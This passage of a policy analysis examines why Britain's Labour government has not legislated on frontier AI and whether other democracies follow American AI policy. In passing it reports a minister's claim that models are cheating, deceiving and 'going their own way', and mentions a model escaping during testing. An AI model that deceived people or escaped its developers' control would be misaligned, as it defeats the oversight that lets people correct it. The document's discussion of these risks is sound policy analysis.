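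### How the promise reached the manifesto

The promise began as an attack on Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister. In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where he said binding rules would probably become necessary but he would not rush to introduce them. Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow technology secretary, called him "inaction man". Labour said it would make companies report to the government before training models above a certain level of capability, and carry out safety tests with independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023).

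In February 2024, Kyle wanted to replace AI companies' voluntary testing agreement with a legal duty to share test data, according to Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*. The same month, he asked the technology secretary in the Commons why she was "waiting for a Labour Government to keep this country safe" (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024)). On June 12, about three weeks before the election, he told London Tech Week that Labour would require frontier laboratories to release their safety data. Labour would also give the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests models, a basis in law, as Davies (2024) reported in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*.

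The manifesto came out the next day. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) put the regulation promise at the top of its story.

Kyle had described a fairly specific law, but the manifesto committed the party only to a law of some kind and did not mention reports before training, shared test data or independent oversight. Press reports trace the idea to Kyle and mention no vote on it at Labour's conference. This fits the usual account of Labour manifestos as the work of the leader's circle.

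### Two King's Speeches and no bill

At the start of each session of Parliament, the monarch reads a speech listing the laws the government plans to pass. In July 2024 the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls this wording "somewhat more tentative" than the manifesto. The background notes didn't describe what the law would contain, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

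Ministers then planned a short bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* summarizes press reports that it would have made the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and given the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers. Labour sources expected the bill before Christmas 2024, but City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that ministers had postponed it until at least the summer of 2025. Kyle, by then technology secretary, later replaced it with a plan for a broader bill in the next session.

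That session opened on May 13, 2026. The King announced 37 bills, none of them to regulate AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). One bill would temporarily relax existing rules so that companies could test new products, including AI.

Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister later that year, told Labour's autumn conference that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to develop a "new global code" on AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) confirmed on December 2 that international agreement would come before any dedicated British law. G20 leaders usually meet late in the year, so a government that waited for them would have well under two years to pass a bill before the next election, which must be held by August 2029.

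Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further, telling the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law alone (Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett (2026), *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*), though few people had claimed that it was. Labour's manifesto had promised a national law without making it depend on other countries.

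### Dependence on American companies

The best-documented reason for the delay is that ministers fear losing what American companies provide, which at first was mainly investment. Kyle said he was dealing with companies that were "outspending our entire British state" on innovation, and that the government should show some humility. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy that quotes him, calls the fear of losing American investment "one possible reason" for the lack of a bill (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). City AM also described ministers as hesitant to discourage American technology firms.

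By 2026 the greater fear was losing access to the models. Reynolds said on the record that a legal requirement might end Britain's access to frontier models. Constantin notes that officials also worry that a new regulator could end the early access American companies give the institute, now called the AI Security Institute. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

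A committee of MPs drew the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. It lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of power to halt a model's deployment. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to Labour. Its Labour chair, Liam Byrne, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

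Smith (2026), who opposes new powers over AI firms in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites some evidence on how much a law might reduce access to AI models. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Britain therefore gets some models late or not at all even without a frontier AI law, and the EU's rate is only four percentage points higher, though it has an AI Act and strict rules on data and digital markets. These figures don't suggest that a modest law would cut Britain off from new models.

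But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company would lose less by leaving. Ritchie and colleagues take this risk seriously and suggest basing the rules on what companies already do. Since then, three American states have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A British law with the same duties would add little to those developers' costs. Reynolds's objection is more persuasive against compulsory testing before release, which none of those states requires.

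### Washington, copyright, new ministers and indifferent voters

The claim that Britain delayed the bill to please Donald Trump rests mostly on anonymous sources. City AM's article cites three people in the Labour Party. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* repeats a similar report from *The Guardian*, along with the concerns of Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who then chaired the Commons science committee. The law firm Lewis Silkin only suspects a "Washington effect" (*AI report card update*, 2026).

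This explanation fits the postponement in early 2025, which came soon after Trump took office. It doesn't explain why the government had no bill ready in July 2024, when Joe Biden was president and American developers already had to report their safety tests. Pressure from Washington probably lengthened a delay that had begun for other reasons.

A dispute over copyright explains part of the delay in 2025 and 2026. Musicians, writers and other artists objected to proposals that would have let AI companies train models on their work more freely. Ministers then wanted to deal with copyright and safety in one bill, according to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*. This tied a fairly popular safety measure to one of the most bitterly contested questions in technology policy, which made delay more likely. But the 2026 King's Speech included neither subject,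 so the copyright dispute can't be the whole reason.

Narayan has since argued that Britain needs no new law. At the 2026 Labour conference he said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the power and data centers to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

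Breese reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position". Owners may sue a company that trains on their material without permission, but that is not a ban on training, and a company that buys licenses can go ahead. The bigger problem with Narayan's argument as a safety policy is that companies train their frontier models abroad and sell them in Britain. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

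**Changes of minister** have less support as an explanation. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025, after the bill had missed its first two dates. The change of prime minister came after the 2026 King's Speech, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) had expected any new leader to face pressure to carry out the manifesto. New ministers may have found it easier to drop a promise they hadn't written, but they didn't cause the original delay.

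No document shows that ministers decided voters wouldn't care. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of respondents in Britain said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, but that doesn't mean they would change their vote over a missing bill. Because the issue mattered little to voters, Labour could delay the bill at little political risk, but that doesn't explain why ministers would want to delay it.

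### The cyber security bill

The government has rejected a frontier AI law but has sought some power over developers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. In September 2026 members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). On October 12 Narayan said the government might strengthen the bill to cover AI loss of control, including reports of near misses.

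A week later the government proposed an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand AI security incidents and stop them from recurring, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith thinks it reaches much further. If an energy company or data center used a model, she writes, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever in the world it is based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, make it test its models and punish it for refusing.

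On Smith's reading, the clause could give ministers more power than the short bill they abandoned, but that power would depend on the developer's connection to an essential service. A laboratory whose unreleased model escaped during training might fall outside the law, even though an escape during testing alarmed people in July.

Under the bill, the government could impose real duties on frontier developers without ever introducing the AI law its manifesto seemed to describe. How strict those duties were would depend largely on later rules, which a minister worried about access to American models could keep very mild.

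### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, a London group, asked British lawmakers to sign a statement calling on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems. The statement says that AI could pose a risk of extinction, that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, and that specialized AI can bring great benefits. This is much milder than ControlAI's own proposal for a 20-year ban on building superintelligence, which lawmakers did not endorse by signing.

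Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at the group, described its method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She and her colleagues wrote to politicians they didn't know, met them one at a time, explained the risk and asked for public support. Between late 2024 and May 2025 she briefed more than 70 of them, from the Commons, the Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Few had heard much about the subject before.

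By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, including Des Browne, a former Labour defense secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. That is an impressive result for a small group, but the Commons and Lords alone have more than 1,400 members, and many of the signers sit in the Lords or on the back benches. The government controls most of the time for debating bills in the Commons, so the signatures can embarrass ministers but don't give anyone the power to bring a bill to a vote.

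The manifesto did help ControlAI's campaign, because the group could ask Labour MPs to support their own party's policy, which is easier than asking them to rebel. It would also help a bill in the Lords, where by convention members don't vote down the main principle of a law the governing party promised in its manifesto.

### What the other parties promised

| Party | AI policy in its 2024 general election manifesto |
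|---|---|
| Conservatives | More than £1.5 billion for large computing clusters |
| Liberal Democrats | A regulatory framework across all sectors, and common global standards for testing and auditing AI |
| Greens | A precautionary approach to AI's risks, in line with European and global efforts |
| Reform UK | No comparable promise on frontier models |
| Scottish National Party | No comparable promise on frontier models |

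The Liberal Democrats' position was closest to Labour's, though they did not single out frontier developers. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat in the Lords, had dismissed the Conservative government's reliance on existing regulators as "toothless exhortation".

The Conservatives are divided. In February 2024 their government accepted that all countries would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems. Five months later, in opposition, the party attacked Labour's plan as a "mystery bill" that would create months of uncertainty (The Stack's *King's Speech*). The complaint was fair, because Labour had told companies that rules were coming but had not described them. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the Lords, has twice introduced his own bill to create an AI authority, but bills from individual members rarely pass without the government's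 help.

In the May 2026 elections, Scottish and Welsh parties had little scope to make a promise like Labour's. A frontier AI law would rely mostly on powers over product safety and national security, which belong to the UK Parliament.

### How often parties keep their promises

Political scientists have found that parties keep more promises than most voters think. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), by Robert Thomson and colleagues, combined studies of more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Researchers selected promises definite enough to check, then used laws, budgets and other records to judge whether the party had kept each one fully, partly or not at all.

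Parties that governed alone kept the most promises, whether or not they had a majority in the legislature. In Britain, single-party governments kept more than 80% at least in part. Parties in coalitions often kept roughly half to two-thirds, because they had to bargain with their partners. They kept more if they held the post of prime minister or if a partner had made a similar promise. *Party Mandates and Democracy* (2019), a book by Elin Naurin, Terry Royed and Thomson, examines the same 12 countries in more detail and also finds that governing parties usually keep their promises.

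By this standard, Labour's promise should have had a very good chance of being kept. The party governs alone with a large majority, and nobody could have stopped it from introducing a bill. So far the promise is an exception, though an 80% rate allows for many. In the studies, a promise to publish a review counts the same as a promise to regulate some of the world's richest companies. Promises to change a policy fail more often than promises to keep it, and this one required a new law aimed mainly at foreign firms.

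The same sentence of the manifesto also promised to ban sexually explicit deepfakes, and in 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create such images of adults without their consent. The two promises had equal standing in the party, so being in the manifesto isn't enough to explain why only one became law. Unlike regulating AI companies, banning deepfakes didn't risk losing a product the government wanted. The Republicans' promise to repeal Biden's AI order was even easier to keep, since it needed only Trump's signature.

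Researchers usually judge a promise at the end of a government's term, so Labour may have until 2029. If the cyber security clause becomes law and ministers use it to make frontier developers test their models, a researcher could reasonably count the promise as partly kept. A voluntary global code would not count, because Labour promised "binding" regulation.

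## Do other democracies follow the United States?

British ministers gave up on a frontier AI law partly because they feared losing access to American models. The United States can therefore affect another country's rules even if nobody there copies an American bill. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choices change another's. Diffusion is easy to confuse with coincidence, since two governments may pass similar laws because the same chatbot alarmed both. American companies' products and American trade threats have clearly affected AI policy in other democracies, but there is much less evidence that the American election campaign has.

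### How policies spread

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They found that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed economically with nearby cities, imitated larger ones, and gave way to pressure from state governments. Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett (2007) describe a similar set of theories for countries in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*. Each of the four mechanisms has different implications for AI regulation.

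**Learning** means adopting a policy because it worked elsewhere. For example, foreign legislators would study the results of California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act and copy the parts that had succeeded. No foreign bill is known to have copied either law, but it would be early for that because neither law has much of a record yet.

**Competition** occurs when governments set their rules in response to rivals for investment, companies and skilled workers. If the United States keeps its rules light, other governments may loosen theirs or put off new ones. Strict American rules would let other governments be strict with less risk of losing business to the United States.

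**Imitation** means adopting a policy because it seems appropriate, which is separate from whether it works. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017) call this emulation in *Policy Diffusion*. After the American warnings of September 2026, imitation would produce a burst of similar pledges abroad. Shipan and Volden found that the effects of imitation faded sooner than those of the other mechanisms, so many of these pledges might not last.

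A government can **pressure** less powerful ones by offering rewards or threatening punishment. Under Trump, the United States is likely to use trade threats to push other countries away from strict AI rules. A president who wanted a treaty could use the same threats to push them toward strict rules.

### Vance in Paris, and the trade threats

Vance aimed his February 2025 speech in Paris at foreign governments as well as Americans. He told the AI Action Summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety (Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit* reported that he hoped to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations. He also said the administration was troubled that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies (Madhani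 and Adamson (2025), in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*). The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the future of AI.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wrote in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* that the speech "reset the global dialogue on international AI policy". It published this on the day of the speech, before anyone could know whether that was true. The French hosts had already moved partly in Vance's direction in 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, when they replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name.

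On the same day, the European Commission, the EU's executive, dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The speech can't have caused the decision, which appeared in an annual work program that officials take months to prepare. But the officials may have anticipated the new administration's hostility.

Trade threats have had clearer results. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Neither dispute was about catastrophic risk, but a government that gives up billions of dollars in revenue to save a trade deal would probably hesitate to order an American company to delay releasing an AI model.

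The European Union has conceded less. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, after complaints from American officials and European companies. It did not propose postponing its power to enforce the rules on the most capable models, and that power took effect on schedule in August 2026. Shipan and Volden found that large cities were less susceptible to pressure than small ones, and the EU, with a market of 450 million people, may be less susceptible too.

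### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, six months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. There was not yet an American campaign on the subject for European legislators to follow.

European legislators were reacting to American companies. The first draft of the EU's AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and legislators added them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later, the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on these models with self-regulation, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral. The duties survived, although the final version was lighter than many members of the European Parliament wanted.

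Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws, since it includes serious harm to fundamental rights. But a voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply, singles out four dangers: biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The first three closely match California's list.

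The Commission can demand documents, have models evaluated, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, according to *Attachez vos ceintures*, a newsletter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

CeSIA doubted that the Commission would use these powers. On July 9, 2026, it and six other European organizations wrote to the Commission's president to ask that Europe apply its own law. Yoshua Bengio and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, supported the letter. European campaigners were arguing about enforcement before Americans had decided whether to have a national law.

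**The Act also limits what national parties can promise.** It stops member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless it expressly allows them, much as federal preemption would stop American states. A Swedish or Dutch party that wanted a government laboratory to approve every frontier model would have to persuade the EU to adopt that requirement. National governments still control matters such as national security and planning permission for data centers. A national manifesto may therefore omit frontier models because the EU has authority over them, as well as because the party lacks interest.

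Some Europeans hope Europe will influence the United States. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends promoting the code of practice as a "global safety baseline", and notes that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed it. A developer that has built a safety process for Europe might find it easiest to use the same one everywhere.

### Australia, Canada and South Korea in 2025

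Before Australia's election of May 3, 2025, a campaign called Australians for AI Safety published a scorecard of the parties based on two demands: an AI safety institute, and an AI act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk systems. The Greens got a "yes", while the governing Labor Party and the conservative Liberal-National Coalition both got question marks, according to the campaign's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

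The group behind the scorecard was testing support for its own proposals, and a question mark doesn't mean a party was opposed. The guardrails would also have covered far more than catastrophic risk. Still, the group had catastrophic risk in mind, and cited a 2024 survey in which Australians made preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes their top priority for AI (Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*).

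The campaign's argument for the institute had little to do with American politics. *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, by Good Ancestors, which coordinated the campaign, notes that Australia had promised to create one in a declaration at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Campaigners could hold both main parties to this promise to other governments.

Labor won, and in November its industry minister, Ayres (2025), announced a safety institute to carry out technical assessments and work with similar bodies abroad. Five months earlier, the Trump administration had removed "safety" from the name of the American institute, which suggests that Australia was not following Washington. The other demand failed when the government published a national AI plan in December 2025 that relied mainly on existing laws and left out the proposed act.

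By July 2026, at least one Australian minister was talking about AI much as American safety campaigners do. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said powerful models were "already doing things their creators never intended: cheating, deceiving, going their own way". *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall 2026) quotes the speech and argues that the country needs to be more ambitious. Charlton spoke two months before Trump called such warnings a hoax. He was describing the behavior of the models, most of them American, and didn't need an American politician to raise the issue first.

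**Canada** had a bill on AI before its 2025 election, but it died in January when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. Trump's tariffs and his talk of annexing the country then dominated the campaign and pushed AI safety off the agenda. Catastrophic risk played no visible part, and there is no known Canadian scorecard like Australia's. The Liberals, who won, promised data centers and wider use of AI. The new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June that he wanted to put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

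The best hint that another democracy learned from American rules comes from South Korea. In December 2024 its legislature passed a law that requires developers of very large AI systems to identify and reduce risks. Officials later set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same number as in Biden's executive order and California's laws. They could easily have picked another number, so they had probably looked at the American texts. The parties did not compete on the issue, however. Lee Jae-myung, who won the presidential election of June 2025, promised to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers.

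### The Netherlands, Sweden and New Zealand

The Dutch voted on October 29, 2025, before the Mythos announcement, the Hugging Face attack and the American campaign, so nothing their parties wrote about AI for that election could have been a reaction to those events. No Dutch party is known to have committed in its program to a law on catastrophic AI risk.

Swedes voted on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay and the day before Trump's "hoax" posts. The parties had written their programs by then. They could have responded to Mythos or to the Hugging Face attack, but they seem to have done little. In June Tankesmedjan Tiden, a think tank close to the Social Democrats, complained in *Makten över framtiden* (2026) that political proposals on AI were conspicuously absent. It said many people, including the right-wing government, were stuck on the idea that Sweden was "falling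 behind" and "losing the race". The think tank wanted policies on the labor market, democracy and the welfare state.

The Swedish government's strategy, adopted in February, aims to put Sweden among the world's top ten countries in AI while managing the risks (Swedish Ministry of Finance, *Sweden's AI Strategy in five minutes*, 2026). The Liberals similarly want Sweden to lead in AI while protecting people's freedom, privacy and security (Liberalerna, *AI och teknikutveckling*). The Social Democrats made household finances, schools, health care and public safety the priorities in the foreword to their election program (Socialdemokraterna, 2026). The government's top-ten goal puts Sweden in competition with other countries, though as a small country it may compete with Denmark and Finland as much as with the United States.

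**New Zealand's parties started with deepfakes.** In February 2026, nine months before the election, the major parties agreed that nobody should use AI to deceive voters, according to 1News' *What parties say about the threat of AI to fool voters* (2026). In *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, the government's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment promised to remove unwanted legal barriers to AI and rely on existing law. The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* reported that in August the Greens were the only party with an AI policy for the election, a one-year moratorium on new consents for data centers.

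The Greens may have taken the idea for their moratorium from New York, where Hochul's came only weeks earlier. They could also have followed the Dutch government, which paused permits for the largest data centers in 2022, or thought of the idea themselves.

New Zealand's Labour Party announced its AI plan on September 9, three days before Amodei's essay. *Labour unveils AI Action Plan* (2026), a summary by the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts, lists four main commitments: an Office of AI to coordinate policy, an online safety regulator, a copyright framework to pay creators, and rules for data centers. None deals directly with catastrophic risk, although an Office of AI could take it up later. Labour's *AI in New Zealand's Interests* does include "safety", along with rights and privacy, among the things the party wants to protect.

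Reuben Davidson, the New Zealand Labour Party's spokesman, wanted large data centers to pay for their own renewable energy and grid connections. "New Zealand households shouldn't be subsidising the power bills of overseas tech companies," he said in the party's *Labour will make AI work for New Zealanders* (2026). Many American Democrats were making the same complaint that month, but Davidson's version has a nationalist element that theirs lacks, because the companies are foreign to New Zealanders.

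Catastrophic risk has been missing from New Zealand's party politics for some time. Before the 2023 election, public health researchers Wilson, Broadbent and colleagues asked the five parties in parliament about long-term global risks, and none mentioned out-of-control AI. The researchers also tried to spread an American policy by asking the parties about a law on managing global catastrophic risks, following an example the United States set in 2022. Only Te Pāti Māori, the Māori Party, was open to considering one.

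Imitation might still influence policy. Andrew Lensen, an AI specialist at Victoria University of Wellington, told The Spinoff that New Zealand's lack of rules was "almost a reputational thing". He said its trading partners all had some form of regulation, and without it "we look out of touch". He was referring to trading partners in general, so his argument could support adopting European or Australian rules as easily as American ones.

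### France before the 2027 presidential election

France is the best test of whether the American debate of September 2026 spread, because its presidential campaign began in earnest just afterward. On September 25, eleven days after Trump's posts, politicians from eight camps were due to debate AI in Marseille. The announced program covered jobs, health, education and technological sovereignty (NewsTele's *BFMTV diffusera « Le grand débat IA de la Présidentielle » vendredi* (2026)). The debate was part of an annual AI conference, so its timing doesn't show that the organizers were reacting to American events.

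In France's debate over AI, Olivier Faure of the Socialist Party made the most relevant proposal. He suggested treating AI like climate change, with an international scientific panel modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, regular summits to agree on common rules, and an authority to evaluate the risks of AI systems. Manuel Bompard of the left-wing France Unbowed also wanted international regulation, and criticized France for not joining a UN working group of about 20 countries. *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer*, an article in the left-wing magazine Regards, reports both proposals and says the debate mostly revolved around national sovereignty.

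The authority Faure proposes would fill a gap only if it did something the EU can't already do, since the Commission's AI Office already evaluates the most capable models for systemic risk. His proposed scientific panel and summits are more original, but they would not settle what happens when a company fails an evaluation. Of the five levels, these proposals belong to the level of one politician's pledges.

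The most alarming language came from David Cormand, a Green member of the European Parliament, who spoke in October of "an existential risk for our civilization and our democracy" (*il y a un risque existentiel pour notre civilisation et notre démocratie*; Poussart, 2026). The program on which he appeared was also about the growing power of American and Chinese technology companies. Someone can call a risk to democracy "existential" without believing that AI might kill everyone, so Cormand's remark is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than it sounds.

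Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the leader of France Unbowed, proposes to "supervise and regulate" the AI industry. In *Mélenchon et l'IA*, Hadjadji (2026) asks whether this falls short of the break with the current system that Mélenchon usually promises.

Five other candidates debated AI on television on December 4: Marine Le Pen, Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann, Gabriel Attal and Bruno Retailleau. Much of the discussion was about using AI to shrink the civil service. Retailleau, of the conservative Republicans, said it could make nearly 300,000 posts unnecessary. He would move half of those workers to front-line jobs and not replace the other half when they retired. Le Pen wanted to make civil servants more productive without necessarily cutting jobs. Glucksmann, the Socialists' candidate, accused his rivals of returning to "obsessions from before AI" and wanted AI and robots to help pay for the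 welfare system, according to LCP's *Ce qu'il faut retenir du débat présidentiel sur l'IA* (2026).

Loupia (2026) reported in *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* that all five called for "sovereign" AI but disagreed about taxing the technology and about European digital rules. Euronews' *What AI policy for France's next president?* (2026) found broad agreement on preparing for economic and social upheaval. None of these three accounts presents catastrophic risk as a main theme of the debate. Glucksmann, as the candidate of Faure's party, now has to decide whether to adopt Faure's proposals.

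The French right was writing about AI before the American campaign. In early 2025 the Patriots for Europe Foundation (2025), linked to the European Parliament group that includes Le Pen's party, held a conference on AI. One section warned of two mistakes in regulation, "blocking everything or letting ourselves be overtaken". Jordan Bardella, the president of Le Pen's party, gave the closing speech. Debout la France, a small nationalist party, went into more detail that year in *Intelligence Artificielle* (2025). The party wants a secure French cloud independent of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, French software for public offices, and strict limits on sending data abroad. The booklet also criticizes publishing French code and data openly, because foreign companies can profit from it.

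French voters might welcome a more cautious candidate. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reports an OpinionWay poll in which 42% wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it temporarily, and only 8% wanted to speed it up in France and Europe. CeSIA, which campaigns for AI safety and commissioned the poll, also reports that distrust of the AI race crosses party lines. As in the United States, people can hold this view without voting on it, which may be why the candidates have mostly talked about the civil service.

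### Does America set the agenda?

| Place | Election or law | Closest thing to a catastrophic-risk policy | Possible American influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, 2024 | Binding duties for models with systemic risk | ChatGPT's release prompted the rules on general-purpose models |
| Canada | April 2025 | None known in a party program | Tariffs crowded out other issues |
| Australia | May 2025 | Greens' support for a safety institute and an AI act | None known; campaigners cited the Seoul summit |
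| South Korea | June 2025 | Law passed in December 2024 | Same computing threshold as Biden's order |
| Netherlands | October 2025 | None known in a party program | None known |
| Sweden | September 2026 | None known in a party program | None known |
| New Zealand | November 2026 | None among Labour's headline commitments | Greens' data center moratorium resembles New York's |
| France | Spring 2027 | Faure's scientific panel and risk authority | Candidates want less dependence on American technology |

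One argument that the United States sets the agenda is that American companies build most of the frontier models. When one of these models hacks a website, it makes news worldwide, and a government that wants to use the model has to deal with an American company. The trade threats add to American influence. Even the French candidates' frequent appeals to "sovereignty" are largely a response to American power.

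But this describes the influence of American companies and trade policy, not that of the American debate over AI safety. If parties abroad were following that debate, their programs should contain some of its main ideas, such as safety frameworks, yearly audits, emergency shutdown powers or a ban on superintelligence. These ideas are largely missing, apart from the EU's law, which came first. The parties wrote instead about deepfakes, public services, growth and electricity.

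Most of these cases make more sense if countries acted on their own timetables. Europe regulated early because the Commission had been working on AI since before ChatGPT. Australia created its institute to keep a promise made in Seoul. Most of the elections came too soon for American events in 2026 to affect them, so they can't show whether foreign parties would respond to a campaign like the American one.

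France is the main exception, though the evidence is mixed. Faure, Bompard and Cormand all spoke within a month of Trump's posts, which is consistent with imitation. By December, the leading candidates were again talking about civil service jobs and taxes, as one would expect if the imitation had faded. But Faure and Bompard were not in the December debate, so the change may only show that different people were speaking. The candidates' written programs for the spring will be better evidence. Labour's June 2024 manifesto in Britain shows that a party can promise rules on frontier models well before they become an American campaign issue.
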